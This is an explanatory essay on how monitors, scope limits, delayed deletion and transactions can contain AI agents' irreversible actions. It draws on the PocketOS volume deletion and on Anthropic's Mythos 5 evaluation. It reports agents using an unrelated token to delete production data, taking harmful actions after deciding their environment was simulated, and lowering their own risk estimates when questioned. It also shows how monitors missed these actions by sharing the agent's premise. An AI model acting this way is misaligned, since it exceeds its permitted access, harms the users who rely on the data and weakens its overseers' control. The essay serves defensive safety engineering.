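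There is direct evidence that a monitor can share the agent's premise. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the reasoning was removed from the transcript, it flagged about 50%. The classifier in Claude Code, which never receives the agent's own messages, would have denied 66%.

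Hiding the agent's reasoning does not fully solve the problem, though. The same classifier would have denied only 7% of the actions of a third model, an internal research version. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like an ordinary exercise and that the classifier's instructions were to leave such exercises alone. If so, the false premise was in the classifier's instructions.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene. A probability margin might have worked if it had used the model's first answer. When researchers replayed one step and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, a monitor should allow an action only when the risk is below 0.05%. But when the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, so a monitor should not rely on the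 agent's own estimates.

A connection test before each run would have been the earliest safeguard, and it would have shown that the environment was not isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now calls for such a test before every evaluation.

### Six requirements of a control margin

The margins for robots and aircraft rely on six conditions, and software meets them unevenly:

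| What the margin needs | Does software provide it? |
|---|---|
| A bound on the model's error | Yes for quantities; for yes-or-no facts, only a bound on how often the model is wrong |
| A distance to danger | For budgets and counts, but rarely for deletions |
| Small changes with small effects | Often not |
| Feedback that corrects errors | Only while the action can still be undone |
| A safe fallback | Usually, because the agent can wait |
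| Time to act | As much as designers build in |

Engineers can measure the spread of errors in a price or a restore time, as they do for a braking rate. Other facts are yes-or-no, such as whether a volume belongs to staging or whether a backup exists. Records of earlier cases can bound how often a monitor gets such facts wrong, but they can't make an individual error smaller.

Distance is the hardest requirement to replace. Suppose an agent means to delete all bookings dated before 2023, which a database command expresses with "<". If the agent types ">" instead, the command deletes the newer bookings and keeps the old ones. An extra space elsewhere would also change the command by one character but have no effect, so the number of changed characters doesn't predict the harm.

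This also rules out the usual way of calculating a margin, which is to multiply a small error by a limit on how fast it can grow. A single wrong character in a command may cause no loss or the loss of the whole table. A learned world model could place commands with similar effects close together in its latent state, but it may omit the fact that matters, as the cart-and-pole encoder omitted the cart's position.

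The number of affected rows is a more useful measure of distance. If the agent expects to delete 2,000 old bookings and a trial run lists 40,000, a monitor can stop the command. This check would not have helped PocketOS, where the call deleted exactly one volume.

Feedback works for much of what a coding agent does. It edits a file, and if a test fails, it edits the file again. But if the agent permanently deletes something, a failed test comes too late to reverse the deletion. Evidence can also arrive in time but have no effect. When researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, it answered that they might up to 88% of the time soon after it had chosen its plan. Hundreds of steps later, it almost never did, although the evidence still pointed to real systems.

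The last two requirements are easier to meet in software. Waiting is usually a safe fallback, and designers can create time to act. The aircraft's speed and the terrain leave the F-16's system less than a second to act, but a cloud provider can decide how long a deletion takes. Railway couldn't have made its customers' agents better at predicting, but after the incident it gave every deletion through the API a 48-hour undo window.

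### Substitutes for distance

Designers can therefore put the margin into the action itself, by making it reversible, limited or gradual. For the deletion of a storage volume, each method covers different errors:

| Method | Applied to the volume | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Keep a copy elsewhere | A wrong belief about who needs the data | Data added after the copy |
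| Delayed deletion | Hide the volume and erase it later | Any error that someone notices in time | Errors that appear later |
| Transaction | Hold the deletion until the whole task passes a check | Problems visible only across several steps | A false premise that the check shares |
| Scope limit | Use a token that works only in staging | A wrong target, whatever the reason | A harmful deletion within staging |
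| Staged execution | Disconnect the volume before deleting it | A user of the volume missing from the records | A user who doesn't need it during the test |
| Premise check | Look up the environment and test a restore | A wrong belief about the present state | A premise that nobody thought to check |

None of them repairs a wrong definition of harm, such as one that ignores outages.

### Undoing the deletion

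*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS met none of them. Its recent backups appeared to be gone, it depended on Railway to recover the data, and customers were already at rental counters.

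Restoring a good snapshot can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then undid the program's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases, while a procedure that merged the versions kept it in all eight. The merge removed the program's edit in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the other four for a person to resolve. PocketOS faced a similar problem once its customers were working from the old copy, because restoring the whole recovered database would have erased any bookings made in the meantime.

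Judging whether an action can be undone requires a prediction. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and put 115 in the irreversible class. One of them then re-rated a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI system. The second rating matched the first for only 75 tools and was more pessimistic for 67. A monitor that asks a person about every action that is hard to undo would also interrupt often. In recorded runs of one agent, their version would have interrupted at least once in 85% of the harmless tasks the agent completed. A rule of asking before every change would have interrupted about the same share.

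Delayed deletion avoids those interruptions, but the window has to be longer than the time someone takes to notice the error. Suppose a billing program needs the volume once a month. A two-day window has about a 7% chance of including the day the program fails, while a 30-day window is almost certain to include it. Longer windows use more storage. An agent that deletes 100 GB a day leaves 200 GB waiting under the shorter window and 3 TB under the longer one, which partly defeats the purpose if its job was to free up space.

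*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's beliefs by cutting its context, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on its surroundings. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier step and restores the files in its workspace. If the agent had deleted a cloud volume after that step, the rewind would create a model mismatch, because the agent's context would again show the volume as present when it was still gone.

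### Holding effects until the end

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. For longer processes, a 1987 design called the saga gives each step a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply such ideas to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken. Neither approach could restore a deleted volume unless a copy exists.

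*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead holds back the effects of an agent's actions. It applies file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. It also records which results led to which later actions. At the end, it checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's policy, then either releases everything or discards it.

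In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a sandbox would have let it run. Cordon collected the planned deletions and discarded them because their number exceeded a set limit. Across 45 risky tasks, it prevented every harmful effect. Stand-ins for existing defenses prevented 14, detected five only afterward and missed 26. Chen, Dong and colleagues built these tasks themselves around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch, so its miss rate on other tasks could be much higher than zero.

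Cordon would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion early, because its prototype gives commands no network access by default. If the deletion had reached the outbox, the final check might have flagged that the access token came from an unrelated file. Deleting a single volume would not have triggered the limit on the number of deletions. Cordon also can't undo an outside effect after releasing it, so a false premise that survives the final check does the same harm as it would without Cordon.

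### Limits on scope and spending

The agent's token came from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane writes that the company did not know it also permitted deletions. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some restricted to one environment, but admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear.

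If the agent's token had worked only in staging, a call to delete a production volume would have failed, whatever the agent or the monitor believed. A scope limit is similar to a mechanical interlock because its protection doesn't depend on a prediction. Someone still has to test that the limit exists. PocketOS, for example, assumed a limit that Railway's system did not enforce.

Spending limits are the closest software equivalent of a margin in meters. Waghmare and Sufi suggest pre-approved budgets for actions whose effects can be reversed at a known cost. Suppose an agent has a $200 budget for mistakes and may make hotel bookings that each cost $20 to cancel. It can make ten bookings before a person has to confirm them. If the fee might be 50% higher than the records show, ten cancellations could cost $300. Counting each booking at $30 keeps the total within budget but allows only six bookings.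 The arithmetic of robust control still applies because the error is a number with a known range.

A dollar limit covers only losses measured in dollars. Deleting a storage volume may reduce the monthly bill, so a spending monitor would register it as an improvement.

### Small steps first

Staged execution restores some of the feedback that a single irreversible action removes. If an agent has 10,000 old files to delete, it can begin with a random batch and wait for complaints. If 5% of the files are still needed, a batch of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 is needed, the chance is about 6%. The test protects against a large error in the agent's selection but not against the loss of a few important files. The first batch must also be recoverable, because it may include files that are still needed.

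An agent can't start with a smaller part of a single volume, but it could disconnect the volume and leave the data in place. Had the agent done this at PocketOS, the application would presumably have failed within seconds, and reconnecting the volume would have ended the outage. Railway's dashboard already offered something similar, letting users collect changes to a project and review them together before any took effect. The agent bypassed this by calling the API directly.

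### Checking the premise

The deletion relied on a few assumptions that someone could have checked: which environment used the volume, whether a copy existed elsewhere, and whether the user wanted it gone. A monitor can check these without a better model of the whole system, but it must identify which assumptions would make the action harmful if they were false.

The check has to be independent of the belief it tests, for the same reason that a monitor should not share the agent's model. A test restore of a backup meets this condition, but rereading the backup records does not.

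Agents may also misread their own checks. In Anthropic's tests, the internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When researchers replayed that stage, the model made the same kind of error 75% of the time.

The answer to a check must also be hard to explain away. In another experiment, researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real. At one decision point, the model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful course about as often as before. When a single line stated that the connected machine was on the public internet, the model never took the original action, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

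Anthropic now advises its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of stating that there is no access. An agent that is told it has no access and then finds that it does may treat the limit as void, whereas an instruction applies whether or not access exists.

Premise checks cover only premises that someone has thought of. Crane did not know that the domain token could delete volumes and so had no reason to check. Considering several theories at once, as the Bayesian guardrail does, helps only if one of them includes the missing fact. A delay or a scope limit doesn't require anyone to identify the error in advance.

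### Delay as lost margin

A late alarm uses up a software agent's margin, much as late braking uses up a robot's, because the agent can complete more actions before the alarm takes effect. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes the company's system, which reviews agents' reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agents keep working during the review. An action may therefore be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it.

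Suppose an agent acts every five seconds and the monitor raises an alarm after one minute. By then the agent has completed about 12 more actions. This is acceptable if all of them can be undone for long enough:

time to flag + time to respond < time during which the action can be undone

If a person takes 30 minutes to respond, the left side is 31 minutes. A deletion with a 48-hour window easily meets the condition. PocketOS's agent made a call with a window of zero, so no asynchronous monitor could have saved the volume, however accurate its predictions were.

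The response can also be inadequate. For some types of request, OpenAI's system can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation. A recorded block does not confirm that the agent's work has stopped, so developers have to check their own records. There is also no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so stopping one could leave a database migration half finished.

Irreversible actions need a check that finishes before they start. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations does this, blocking an escape attempt before the tool call runs. At two seconds per check, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would wait 67 minutes for checks. If only 1% of those actions are irreversible and the monitor can identify them, checking only those would reduce the wait to 40 seconds.

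A check can also come too early. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that several seconds or more can pass between an agent reading a web page and acting, and the page may change in that time. Suppose other people change the relevant facts about a volume once an hour on average. After 30 seconds, the chance that a check is out of date is 0.8%. Waiting half an hour for human approval makes an error of judgment less likely, but raises that chance to 39%.

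The remedy is to check again at the moment of action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A version check refuses the action if anything about the resource has changed. A predicate check tests only the facts that make the action safe, such as whether any service still uses the volume. If one change in ten matters, the version check raises nine false alarms for every necessary refusal. The predicate check avoids these false alarms if its designer has listed the right facts.

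Even then, a service could start using the volume between the second check and the deletion. A cloud provider can prevent this by accepting delete commands that include a condition, so that its system deletes the volume only if no service is using it at that moment.
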